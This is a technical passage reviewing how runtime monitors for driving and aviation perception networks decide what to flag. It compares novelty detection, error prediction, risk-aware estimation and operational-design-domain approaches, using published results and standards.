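Here μₖ is the centre of cluster k, Σₖ describes its spread and shape, and N is the bell-shaped density with that centre and spread. The weight πₖ is the share of training images that the cluster accounts for, so the weights add up to 1.

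Suppose, with invented numbers, that each image has only one feature and the training images form two clusters, each with a spread of 1. Narrow streets make up 70% of the images and centre on 0, and wide avenues make up the other 30% and centre on 5. A new image at 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −1.4, one at 2.5 has −4.0, and one at 10 has −14.6. With a threshold of −5, the monitor would flag the image at 10 but accept the one at 2.5, which doesn't exactly match anything in the training data but isn't far from either cluster.

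Adding clusters always improves the fit to the training features, but the improvement may only be overfitting. Keser and colleagues chose the number of clusters by the Akaike information criterion, which penalises every extra parameter. With 768 features, each extra cluster adds about 296,000 parameters, so the criterion favours adding one only if the total log-likelihood rises by more than that number.

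The other main density model is a normalizing flow, a learned transformation that moves the training features until they form a single standard bell-shaped cloud. To score a new image, the monitor applies the same transformation to the image's features, looks up the cloud's density at the point where they land, and corrects for how much the transformation stretched the space around them. More stretching raises the density estimate, because the flow has to spread out tightly packed training images to match the cloud.

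This works only if the transformation is reversible, so that no two feature vectors land on the same point. The flow therefore works in small steps, each of which leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to calculate how to scale and shift the other half. Because the first half doesn't change, one can repeat the calculation and undo the step. The amount of stretching is also easy to compute, because it depends only on the scaling factors. A flow can follow curved and irregular shapes that a mixture would need many clusters to fit.

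Flows sometimes give novel images a higher likelihood than their training images, a known weakness that *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to reduce. One result from Keser and colleagues looks like an example. With features from their smallest autoencoder, the flow had an AUROC of 0.42 on Lost and Found, so it ranked images with obstacles as more familiar than images of ordinary streets more than half the time. The problem disappeared on this dataset with good pretrained features.

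The threshold still has to be chosen. Keser and colleagues describe setting it with a few normal and a few novel images, which means partly anticipating what will be novel, something the view was meant to avoid. Their reported error rates use the standard 95% rule, which needs only normal images.

### What the monitor detects

The normal images in the main tests came from the Cityscapes validation set. The novel ones included images of real obstacles from Lost and Found, Cityscapes scenes into which an image generator had painted new objects, and Cityscapes scenes with synthetic fog. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, which here is the share of novel images that the monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. A lower FPR95 is better.

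| Method | Lost and Found | Synthetic objects | Dense synthetic fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score of a segmentation network | 0.50 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.97 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| GradNorm on the same network | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.94 | 0.98 / 0.06 |
| Flow on features from ImageNet training | 0.86 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 0.35 |
| Flow on Grounding DINO features | 0.95 / 0.16 | 0.99 / 0.02 | 1.00 / 0.00 |

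The last two rows use the same SwinB architecture, so the difference between them comes from the pretraining. Grounding DINO learned from large collections of labelled objects, and a model that has learned what a traffic cone looks like will probably give a street with a cone noticeably different features than a street without one. Keser and colleagues checked that none of the test sets was in Grounding DINO's training data.

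GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the gradients in the segmentation network, detects fog almost perfectly but does worse than chance at detecting inserted objects. Keser and colleagues suggest that it reacts more to changes across the whole image than to a single new object. A monitor that behaved this way would flag snow but miss a mattress in the road.

The energy score's failure on dense fog is strange, because fog changes the whole scene and GradNorm separates the same images using the same network. The failure may partly result from how thousands of per-pixel outputs are combined into a single score for the image. The older methods in the comparison come from image classification, and none is a specialised road-anomaly detector like those Gao and colleagues tested. The table therefore shows that the flow is a good way to judge whole frames, but not that it finds obstacles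 better than the best methods built for that task.

Keser and colleagues judge whole frames because, they argue, pixel-level detectors raise too many false alarms. They also argue that a shift in one part of an image makes an undetected shift elsewhere likely, so the car should process the whole frame again. But a flag on the whole frame doesn't give the mattress's location, which the car needs to steer around it.

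Mild changes are harder to detect. The best system's FPR95 was 0.36 in light synthetic fog and 0.00 in dense fog. On real images from ACDC, it was 0.02 at night, 0.04 in snow, 0.08 in fog and 0.35 in rain. The "rain" images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped. On synthetic images with raindrops on the lens, the same system made almost no errors. For the ACDC tests, Keser and colleagues fitted the monitor to ACDC's own clear-weather images, so that the camera and places stayed roughly the same and mainly the conditions changed.

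If any departure from the training data should be flagged, the monitor fails when it accepts a third of the lightly fogged images, because the training data contains no light fog. Accepting them may still be right in practice, since light fog may do little harm to the network's performance. But the monitor also accepted about as many images of wet roads, which reflect headlights and hide lane markings. A likelihood measures how far the features have moved, and shifts of the same size can be harmless or dangerous.

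There is also reason to expect worse results outside these tests. Keser and colleagues tried 95 combinations of 19 feature extractors and five ways of modelling the features, and picked the best after seeing how they did on the novel images. An engineer who has to choose before an unexpected shift arrives can't do this, and no combination was best on every test. A version of CLIP with a flow had an FPR95 of 0.22 on ACDC's rain, better than the overall winner, but 0.67 in light fog.

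Other differences between the image sets may also partly explain the results on objects. Lost and Found shows different streets from Cityscapes, and the comparison includes no Lost and Found images without obstacles, so some of the AUROC of 0.95 could come from the streets. The synthetic objects avoid this problem because they are placed in Cityscapes scenes, but an image generator can leave faint traces, and the monitor may be detecting those. With Grounding DINO features, using a flow instead of a mixture raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99 on the synthetic objects, but only from 0.91 to 0.95 on real obstacles. This difference is consistent with the monitor detecting generator traces, but does not prove it.

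A more basic difficulty is that "improbable under the training data" has no fixed meaning, because the density depends on the features. Stretching the feature space changes which images lie in crowded regions. In the test with synthetic objects, a flow trained on the same images each time failed to flag 2% of the novel images with Grounding DINO features, 53% with ImageNet features and 69% with features from the largest DINOv2 model. The choice of feature extractor therefore decides a good part of which changes matter, although flagging every departure was supposed to make that decision unnecessary. The people who trained the extractor probably weren't thinking about road safety when they made their choices.

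### Filtering images of Indian roads

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the monitor helps a driving network. They ran three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian Driving Dataset, and used the flow on Grounding DINO features to rank the Indian images by their likelihood under Cityscapes. They then kept only the images with the highest likelihood and measured the mIoU again.

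| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58% | 45.85% | 34.22% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73% | 46.81% | 35.40% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86% | 48.35% | 36.59% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38% | 50.52% | 38.36% |

On a favourable reading, the score tracks risk. Every step of filtering raised the mIoU for all three networks, and Keser and colleagues put the gain at up to 5.8 points. The monitor used neither the networks' outputs nor any Indian labels. If familiarity were unrelated to errors, keeping the most familiar quarter of the images would have left the mIoU about the same, as keeping a random quarter would. The result is better than the one from 2023, where more familiar images outside the training domain went with worse labels.

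The unfavourable reading is that the monitor discards three quarters of the images for that gain. If mIoU behaved like a simple average over images, which it does only roughly, the ResNet-50 network would have scored about 42% on the discarded images and 49% on the rest. It would therefore have done only moderately worse on the discarded images, and still poorly on the ones the monitor accepted. Choosing a better network helps more, since ResNet-50 scored higher on the full set of Indian images than MobileNetV3 did on the quarter most familiar to it.

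A second measure in the same test supports the unfavourable reading. It is the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes. For ResNet-50 it rose from 62.8% to 65.2%, but for the other two networks it fell slightly between the 50% and 25% filters, the last step of filtering and the one that sacrificed the most.

This experiment does not penalize discarding an image. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable backup driver. A real car that handed over on three frames out of four would do little of its own driving. The researchers expect larger gains on a mixture of German and Indian scenes. That is likely, but much of the gain would come from rejecting the Indian scenes.

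The test shows a modest link between familiarity and accuracy. It doesn't show that likelihood is the best way to find risky images, because it doesn't compare likelihood with a filter based on the segmentation network's own confidence. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets up a similar comparison for a model that plans the car's path. For a novelty score, it fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's features, compressed to 128 dimensions. It also trains other monitors directly on the model's failures, such as collisions and large errors in the predicted path.

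### When a whole country is unfamiliar

The filtering test ranks Indian images against one another and does not apply the monitor's threshold. With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal Cityscapes images, the best system and most of the other versions accepted almost none of the Indian images. They would have rejected nearly all of the most familiar quarter, on which the networks did best.

Critics can fairly object that such a monitor is useless in India, because an alarm on every frame doesn't help the car distinguish an empty road from one with a cow on it. Stating in the manual that the system is not for use in India would give the same information without any computation, whereas Grounding DINO's image encoder processes only about 16 full-size images a second on a data-centre graphics card.

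Defenders can reply that the alarm is correct. Nobody has shown that the network works in India, and when Keser and colleagues tried three networks there, the mIoU was between 34% and 46%. A car that drives on because the roads look manageable relies on luck. The constant alarm is also useful to engineers as a sign that they should collect Indian images, test the network on them and probably retrain it. A note in the manual works only for changes that somebody foresaw, but the same monitor would also respond to a dirty lens or smoke from a factory fire, if its features reflect them.

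The reply is convincing for the first day in India, but less so later. Suppose the engineers test an improved network there and it does well, even though its training images are still all German. They now have evidence about Indian roads, so the argument from untested conditions no longer supports an alarm. The monitor still flags every frame, because it was fitted to the German images. The argument is about the conditions in which engineers have tested the network, but the method models the images they trained it on. The two nearly coincide in the experiments by Keser and colleagues, but they will increasingly differ in a car that engineers keep testing in new places.

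Engineers could fit the density to every image on which the network has passed a test. But no two frames are identical, so similarity to the tested images is a matter of degree, and the argument depends on a point beyond which the test results are no longer evidence of how the network will perform. The 95% rule doesn't locate that point, because it ignores the network's performance. It would set the same threshold for a network that fails in the lightest fog and one that drives well in a blizzard, and it flags one ordinary German frame in twenty for both.

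The tests in India may also give mixed results, with the network labeling wide highways well and crowded markets badly. The engineers would then want the monitor to accept the highways and flag the markets, although the training data contain neither. To fit such a monitor, they have to record which images the network got right. The monitor then flags images where the network is likely to be wrong, and distance from the training data is only one clue to where that will happen.

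## The view that a monitor should flag the network's own errors

A third view is that a monitor should flag whatever the network gets wrong and nothing else. Engineers in effect hold this view if they want a monitor to accept Indian highways and flag Indian markets because the network performs well on the highways but not in the markets. On this view, the monitor should also flag an ordinary sunny frame in which the network misses a pedestrian, even though nothing in the frame is new.

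Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), the four researchers who introduced safety gain and availability cost, argue for this view in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. In their view, a monitor exists to stop wrong outputs before they cause an accident. Researchers adopted novelty detection as a stand-in for error detection because networks tend to do worse on data unlike their training data. But when test images are labelled, researchers can count the errors directly, so they have no good reason to grade a monitor on novelty detection instead.

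### Model scope

Let f(x) be the network's output for an input x, and Ω(x) the correct output. The model scope of f is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and flags all others. Because D_f depends on the network f, retraining the network changes what the monitor should flag, even if the roads stay the same. A novelty detector is instead meant to accept inputs from the training distribution, a set that is the same for every network with the same training data.

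The training distribution and the model scope can differ in two ways. Some inputs lie outside the training distribution but inside the model scope, such as a street under light snow that the network labels correctly. This is harmless novelty, and a monitor that flags it makes the car less available without making it safer. Other inputs lie inside the training distribution but outside the model scope. An example might be a child half hidden by a parked car on a sunny German street. A perfect novelty detector accepts this frame because nothing in it is new, so it does not flag the network's error. Dangerous inputs that closely resemble the training data are near-distribution hazards.

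Guérin and colleagues show both mismatches with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog. They ran the same classifier on the test images at increasing levels of brightness. It correctly classified 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at brightness factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4.

It is hard to say where "out of distribution" begins in this series. At factor 2 every image has changed, but a monitor that flagged them all would discard about four correct answers for every error it caught. At factor 4 it would catch more errors, but more than a third of the answers it flagged would still be correct. The researcher has to choose where to draw the line between factors, whereas the model scope doesn't require one. A perfect error monitor accepts one cat even at factor 4, because the classifier still recognises it, and flags one frog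 in the original, unbrightened image, which the classifier gets wrong.

One could keep the older term by calling a set of images out-of-distribution when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Guérin and colleagues point out that this definition describes a whole set, not a single image. It also depends on the network, so anyone who adopts it already accepts much of their argument.

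Their definition is slightly less clear-cut than they claim. They ask whether one heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. If nobody can tell, Ω(x) has no clear value, and it is unclear what would count as an error. For a car, Ω(x) should describe the street rather than the picture. If a pedestrian is in the road but the camera can't make them out in a blizzard, a network that reports an empty road is still wrong.

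### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They could simulate such a detector from the test labels, which identify the novel images.

The tests all used image classification. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) each served as normal data. The team paired each collection with nine novel datasets. Three contained new classes, three contained the normal images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes calculated to fool the network. Running the 27 pairings on two network architectures gave 54 tests.

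Recall here is the share of the network's errors that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that the network got wrong. In the 18 tests with new classes, the median recall was below 0.93, so in most of them the flawless detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all on normal images. Recall was even lower for changed appearance and for attacks. Precision also fell because the detector flagged many images that the network had classified correctly.

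For new classes, precision was exactly 1 in every test, but this isn't evidence that the detector is good. A classifier can't correctly label a class that isn't on its list, so every image of a new class is an error by definition.

The brightness figures show how such numbers arise. On a test set of 1,000 original CIFAR-10 images and the same 1,000 at brightness factor 3, the network gets 63 of the originals and 448 of the bright ones wrong. A flawless novelty detector would flag all the bright images, catching 448 of the 511 errors (a recall of 0.88) but also discarding 552 correct answers (a precision of 0.45). If images of new classes replaced the 1,000 bright ones, recall would be 1,000 out of 1,063, or 0.94.

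Recall depends heavily on this even mix of normal and novel images, which cars don't encounter on the road. If only 10 images in 1,000 showed a new class, and the network got 6.3% of the other 990 wrong, the same flawless detector would catch 10 of about 72 errors, or 14%. The published median therefore probably overstates how well novelty detection catches errors. A defender of novelty detection could answer that the 10 errors on new objects might be the ones that kill somebody, and a count of errors doesn't show whether they are.

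Grading monitors by how well they detect novelty can also lead to choosing the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently at finding novel images than at finding errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training images' features and flags anything outside them. It had the highest recall of errors but not of novel images.

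The view also changes how engineers should fit a monitor. One of the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such images are often outliers, and they stretch the monitor's boxes. Leaving them out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised its average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision fell by too little to show at two decimal places.

### The same image and two networks

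Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, start from the dispute about changed appearance and reach nearly the same definition. They give each test image a target z, which is +1 if f(x) equals the true label y and −1 otherwise. The monitor should accept the images with z = +1 and reject the rest, whatever the reason for the error.

Under this definition, the two older views are special cases. The monitor should accept every known class in a new style if the network classifies all such images correctly. It should reject every change of style if the network misclassifies all of those images and makes no errors on familiar ones. Real networks fall between these extremes, and their positions vary considerably.

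Averly and Chao compared two ImageNet classifiers on artistic renditions of known classes. A standard ResNet-50 classified 36% of them correctly, and a ResNet-50 from CLIP classified 61% correctly. A monitor that accepted every rendition would therefore accept mostly wrong answers from the standard network, while one that rejected every rendition would discard mostly right answers from the CLIP network. They also tried to reject every rendition using the softmax score, with the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images. This monitor wrongly accepted 72% of the renditions with the standard network and 92% with the CLIP network. It was worse at detecting novelty with the CLIP network, but only because that network classified the renditions more accurately and with more confidence.

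The main comparison, again for image classification, covered five detectors on a range of networks. The softmax score, the oldest and simplest of the five, was best at separating right from wrong answers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, whichever network it monitored. It was generally best on images with a changed appearance too. On new classes, no detector was best for every network. This makes it hard to choose a single score for all three cases, and Averly and Chao suggest combining softmax with another method.

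More accurate networks usually made errors easier to detect. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its errors were harder to tell from its correct answers. Averly and Chao suspect that some training tricks make networks overconfident. A carmaker that switches to a better perception network could therefore make its monitor worse at catching errors, even without changing the monitor's code.

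They also changed the usual 95% rule to count only the normal images that the network classifies correctly. This allows a stricter threshold, because errors tend to have low scores. With the standard ResNet-50, all five detectors caught more images of new classes. The detectors also rejected more normal images, but the network had misclassified most of those.

### Predicting errors during a drive

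A car can't check whether f(x) equals Ω(x) on the road, because if it had the correct output it wouldn't need the network. Every monitor therefore has to infer errors from clues, and novelty is a clue that can be used without collecting past failures. Guérin and colleagues accept this. They use the model scope as a standard for grading monitors, which needs correct labels only during testing, and they expect that most existing novelty detectors can stay in use. It is still an open question how well novelty indicates errors compared with other clues.

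Recent driving research often trains a second network to predict the first one's errors. *LFA* (2026) aims to predict, for each frame, whether an object detector has made an error. Its monitor takes activations from several layers of the detector and learns how much each layer matters.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, report how hard it is to flag a network's errors on real driving data. They monitored CenterPoint, a network that finds objects in lidar scans, on nuScenes, a large collection of recorded drives. A frame counted as an error if CenterPoint missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The monitor summarises each channel of CenterPoint's activations with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network then uses the summaries from four successive frames to estimate the probability of an error.

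Its AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a version that used one frame. A novelty score, the distance to the 50 most similar error-free training frames, reached 0.62. CenterPoint's own confidence scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. This result differs from Averly and Chao's because the tasks differ. A classifier gives an answer for every image and can give that answer a low score, but a detector that misses a pedestrian produces no box and therefore no score. Yatbaz and colleagues add that frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so the highest score in the frame is likely to be high. The success of softmax in classification is therefore weak evidence that it can reveal missed objects on the road.

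In the test, 15% of frames contained an error. The table combines this share with the monitor's false alarm rates to give counts per 1,000 frames.

| Share of errors to catch | Error frames caught | Error frames missed | Error-free frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 76 | 203 |
| 80% | 122 | 31 | 425 |
| 90% | 137 | 15 | 544 |
| 95% | 145 | 8 | 643 |

The three columns of counts, divided by 1,000, give the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. At the 95% setting, the monitor would raise an alarm on nearly four frames in five, so no designer could let the alarm trigger a stop. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend the monitor only as a lightweight addition to other evidence.

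A monitor with more information can do far better, at least on easier data. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to predict when the object detector YOLOv8 misses a person. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a foundation model. Two small networks convert the two sets of features into vectors of 64 numbers, and are trained so that the vectors point the same way when YOLOv8 has found everyone and different ways when it has missed someone. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the angle between the vectors is wide.

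This monitor separated images with a missed person from images without one with an AUROC of 0.93 on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs that is not specific to driving. Three novelty detectors applied to YOLOv8's features scored between 0.52 and 0.55. They were unlikely to do well, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs and the typical failure contained nothing new.

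The comparison was uneven, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their monitor was trained on labelled failures and the novelty detectors were not. Comparisons among monitors with the same labels are more informative. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. When the full monitor was set so that it wrongly rejected 5% of safe images, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the images it accepted. A version with an ordinary classifier in place of the angle reached 83.7%, while classifiers that used only DINO's features reached 69.1%. The angle therefore adds little, and most of the benefit seems to come from combining labelled failures with the detector's own features, as one would expect if errors depend on the network as well as the image.

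These experiments also needed a definition of error. The condition f(x) = Ω(x) is clear for a classifier with one label per image, but a segmentation network almost never labels every pixel of a street correctly, so its model scope would be nearly empty without some tolerance for mistakes. Yatbaz and colleagues counted an object as found if CenterPoint placed it within three metres, and a stricter limit raised the monitor's AUROC. In driving, this view therefore replaces an arbitrary boundary around the training distribution with an arbitrary standard for acceptable output.

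### Errors that nobody has collected

A monitor trained on known failures may miss new kinds, which would defeat much of its purpose. The results of Zimmermann and colleagues partly support this. On six kinds of image with a changed appearance, from cartoons to bad weather, their monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.80, while the best novelty detector's rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Novelty predicts errors better when the images are novel. The trained monitor still did better on average, but in the bad-weather images it accepted, YOLOv8 missed almost three in ten people.

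The same problem affects thresholds. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 combinations of image classifier and monitor against new classes, changed appearance and adversarial attacks. They graded the monitors on how well they detected the classifier's errors, and varied the images used to set the threshold. The best results came from normal images plus examples of the exact threat the monitor would face. Without those examples performance dropped, and adding examples of other threats didn't make up for the loss. Their illustration suggests that a mix of threats spreads the scores of right and wrong answers so widely that the chosen threshold suits no particular threat.

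This is a real limit, but it doesn't favour novelty detection. Dang and colleagues tested standard detectors such as softmax and Outside-the-Box, which are not trained on past failures. They used examples only to set the thresholds, which any monitor needs. When the threat was not known in advance, the best policy they found was to use only normal images and choose the threshold that maximises the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct answers accepted. This policy beat the usual 95% rule on that same measure.

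Better thresholds can't solve the problem of the mattress. Zimmermann and colleagues count only missed people as errors, and Yatbaz and colleagues count only eight kinds of road user. If the detector draws no box around a mattress, neither method records an error, so a monitor trained on those labels isn't trained to flag it. The rule that every new class is an error holds for classifiers because they must always choose a class, whereas an object detector can output nothing. To apply the rule to driving, engineers would have to label the missed mattress as an error, perhaps by counting anything solid on the road, and then collect enough examples to train the monitor.

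### Errors that make no difference

The view also treats all errors alike, although many have no effect on the drive. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone, which is less likely to collide with something if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed than if it fails to detect a nearby tree. They call the conditions in which one can trust a model's predictions its "domain of competence", and note that competence depends on the measure chosen, such as the accuracy of the labels or how well the drone lands. They conclude that judging how uncertain a model is about its input is a necessary first step but not enough, because the same error can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another.

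Researchers had already applied this idea to testing car perception. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detected objects by their influence on the planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path. People who compared detection results for the same scene agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) measures how much an error changes the planner's estimate of how good its options are, since an error can distort that estimate even when the car takes the same path. According to *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), the drawback of a score based on one planner is that it is hard to tell whether the detector or the planner is to blame for a bad result, since a better planner might cope with the same error.

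Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the idea into a monitor for use during the drive. Suppose the radar detects a car that the camera has missed, and the system has noticed the disagreement. The method then works in four steps:

1. It builds an alternative scene that includes the missing car.
2. It predicts many possible futures for both scenes, given the path that the vehicle plans to take, and assigns each a cost, which is higher when, for example, a collision would come sooner.
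3. It sets a limit θ so that the cost stays within θ in, say, 99% of the futures of the scene as first perceived.
4. It estimates Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ), where A is the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in the alternative one. This is the chance that the true situation is dangerous when the perceived one looks fine. It raises an alarm if it can be confident that the chance is above 0.9.

If the missing car is about to cross the planned path, B might exceed θ in 97% of futures, and the monitor raises an alarm. If the car is parked in a side street, the figure might be 2%, and the monitor raises no alarm, although the camera has failed in the same way both times.

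Antonante and colleagues designed 100 simulated scenes by hand, each with at least one perception failure. The vehicle crashed in 24 of them. The best version of the method flagged 22 of those 24 scenes and only 5 of the other 76, and its alarms came 4.7 seconds before the crash on average. An ideal error monitor would have raised an alarm in all 100 scenes, 76 of them needlessly. Because the researchers chose the scenes, that proportion doesn't estimate how many errors are harmless on real roads, but it does show that errors can be as poor a predictor of danger as novelty is of errors.

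The experiment left out the hardest part, because Antonante and colleagues specified which failure had occurred and built the alternative scenes from the true positions of objects, with some noise added. A real car would first need a monitor that detects the failure, and the one by Yatbaz and colleagues doesn't identify which object is missing. The method also assumes that at least one part of the perception system has perceived the scene correctly. If the camera and the radar both miss the mattress, no alternative scene contains it, and the estimated risk stays low until the car hits it.

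## The view that the operational design domain should decide

On the fourth view, what a monitor should flag depends on the conditions that the carmaker undertook to handle. When the car meets something unfamiliar, the first question is whether the maker claimed that the car could cope with it. A monitor can only infer errors during a drive, but these conditions are easier to establish because the maker wrote them down before selling the car.

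The argument rests on the safety case, the documented chain of arguments and evidence that engineers use to show that a system is safe. Every claim in a safety case holds only for stated conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* states that nobody can assume the guarantees still hold once the system is outside its ODD. If the makers claimed only that the car can drive on German streets in dry daylight, the car should not rely on its network in snow, even if the network happens to label the snowy street correctly. The claim also covers unusual events inside the domain, such as something falling off a lorry, so the makers can't excuse a crash there by calling the scene unusual.

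This view has the same burden of proof as the view that any departure from the training data should be flagged, but it flags departures from the operational design domain instead. Once engineers have shown that the network works on Indian highways, the makers can add those highways to the domain and the alarm stops, even if every training image is still German. Makers could also silence any alarm by widening the domain without showing that the network works there, so the view depends on good evidence in the safety case.

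### Definitions and standards

The car industry mostly takes its definition of the operational design domain (ODD) from SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, whose April 2021 revision is still current. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in full. The ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, place and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

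EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses almost the same words in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which Dario and colleagues quote. But EASA's conditions apply to a single "AI/ML constituent", such as a perception network, while SAE's apply to a whole driving system or feature. The two domains can differ within one car. For example, a car with a good lidar might be able to drive at night even if its camera network can't work in the dark, so darkness would be inside the car's domain but outside the network's. Dario and colleagues add that the literature is unclear on whether an ODD lists the conditions engineers would ideally cover or only those they can specify.

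For the contents of an ODD, the main reference is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), or ISO 34503, from the International Organization for Standardization. It is in its first edition and sorts conditions into three groups:

- Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as zones, road types, lane markings, junctions and roadworks.
- Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections.
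- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

For the network trained on clear days in German cities, a maker might define the domain as "city streets in Germany with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight, without snowfall, with rain below 2.5 mm an hour, among cars, cyclists and pedestrians". The rain limit is the standard's own example. A maker whose system can handle only light rain has to state that limit, because listing a broad condition such as rainfall includes every form of it, even a cloudburst. Similarly, everything inside a listed zone belongs to the domain unless the maker excludes it, so the maker is committed to handling even objects nobody thought of, such as a mattress.

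According to the same standard, no practical ODD definition will cover everything that happens where the car is deployed. The rule about silence therefore determines who is responsible for the mattress, but not whether the car can deal with it. The standard is also meant mainly for cars at levels 3 and 4 of SAE's scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level 5 car by definition has an unlimited ODD, so a monitor that only enforced the ODD would never raise an alarm.

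Another standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the specification has a gap or a component performs too poorly. The 2022 edition still applies, and its replacement was a working draft in July 2026. According to Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, the standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Before release, makers must validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. While the cars are in use, makers must also run field monitoring to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks as the world changes.

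Neither duty, as Abrecht and colleagues describe it, requires a component that flags single frames. A maker could presumably do its field monitoring by analysing recordings from its fleet. Abrecht and colleagues do list monitoring for unseen data as one possible way to reduce risk. They also say that their way of listing a network's weaknesses helped inspire ISO PAS 8800, an AI safety standard that was still in preparation when they wrote.

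ISO 21448 distinguishes what is unknown from what is hazardous, and an example shows why. A car meets a new kind of road sign that requires it to stop. If the network doesn't recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires a stop, the car stops and no hazard arises, even though the input was new and the output was wrong.

### Words and pixels

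An ODD is written in words, but a perception network receives pixels, so Abrecht and colleagues distinguish two distributions. The ODD distribution describes how often different road types, weather and road users occur in the conditions the system is meant for. The sensor data distribution describes what one sensor records in those conditions. A camera and a lidar on the same car share an ODD distribution but produce very different data.

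Sensor data can change while the car stays within its operational design domain. An ageing camera or a new way of normalising its images shifts the data, even though the car is on the same streets in the same weather. The car can also leave the domain described above without the street looking much different, as when rain increases from 2.4 to 2.6 mm an hour or the car crosses from Germany into Austria. A detector that compared pixels perfectly would therefore flag the ageing camera but miss the border crossing.

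Longer descriptions don't close this gap. Abrecht and colleagues consider a single intersection. Engineers can list its lanes, lights, signs and road users, along with their colours, textures and lighting, but the combinations are practically infinite at the level of pixels. They conclude that even determining which properties of the world are relevant is practically impossible. In their account, engineers use the ODD to plan where and in what conditions to record data, and the recordings then include details that nobody specified.

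Some details will still be missing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and which many detection datasets lack, so a network would usually classify the rider as a pedestrian. An ODD defined as "city traffic" has included scooters since the first one appeared on the road, but the training data does not include them until somebody collects and labels new images.

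The 2025 review of detection for safety assurance uses a traffic-sign detector built for the European market to distinguish three such gaps. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside the ODD, but the training data don't cover that part of it adequately. The detector can also fail on a sign that the data do cover, because the engineers chose training settings that kept it from learning that sign.

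According to the review, OOD detection should notice when the system has left its ODD. A detector that learns from images seems unlikely to do this well. A Chinese speed limit sign is a red ring around a black number, much like a German one, so a detector trained on European signs is unlikely to flag it. It is more likely to flag a rare European sign, which the makers promised the system would handle. The car's position is much better evidence that it is in China.

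### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues (2026) built a set of monitors based on these distinctions and tested them together. Their experiment concerns aircraft rather than cars and uses the runway network, which draws a box around the runway in each image.

On this view, possible images fall into three overlapping regions. The largest is the operational design domain (ODD). The training distribution lies inside it, because engineers are supposed to collect data that match the ODD's stated conditions. The third region is the model scope, the inputs that the network gets right, which only partly overlaps the training distribution. Each mismatch between regions is a separate threat with its own monitor. Images outside the ODD are ODD violations, images inside the ODD but unlike the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD) threats, and images that resemble the training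 data but still cause mistakes are in-distribution errors.

The runway detector's ODD requires that the runway has the usual markings, the aircraft is in the landing cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides the runway in the image, and it is clear daylight without fog or rain. The landing cone is a set of ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude (how it is tilted and where it points). For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its track and rolled no more than 10 degrees to either side.

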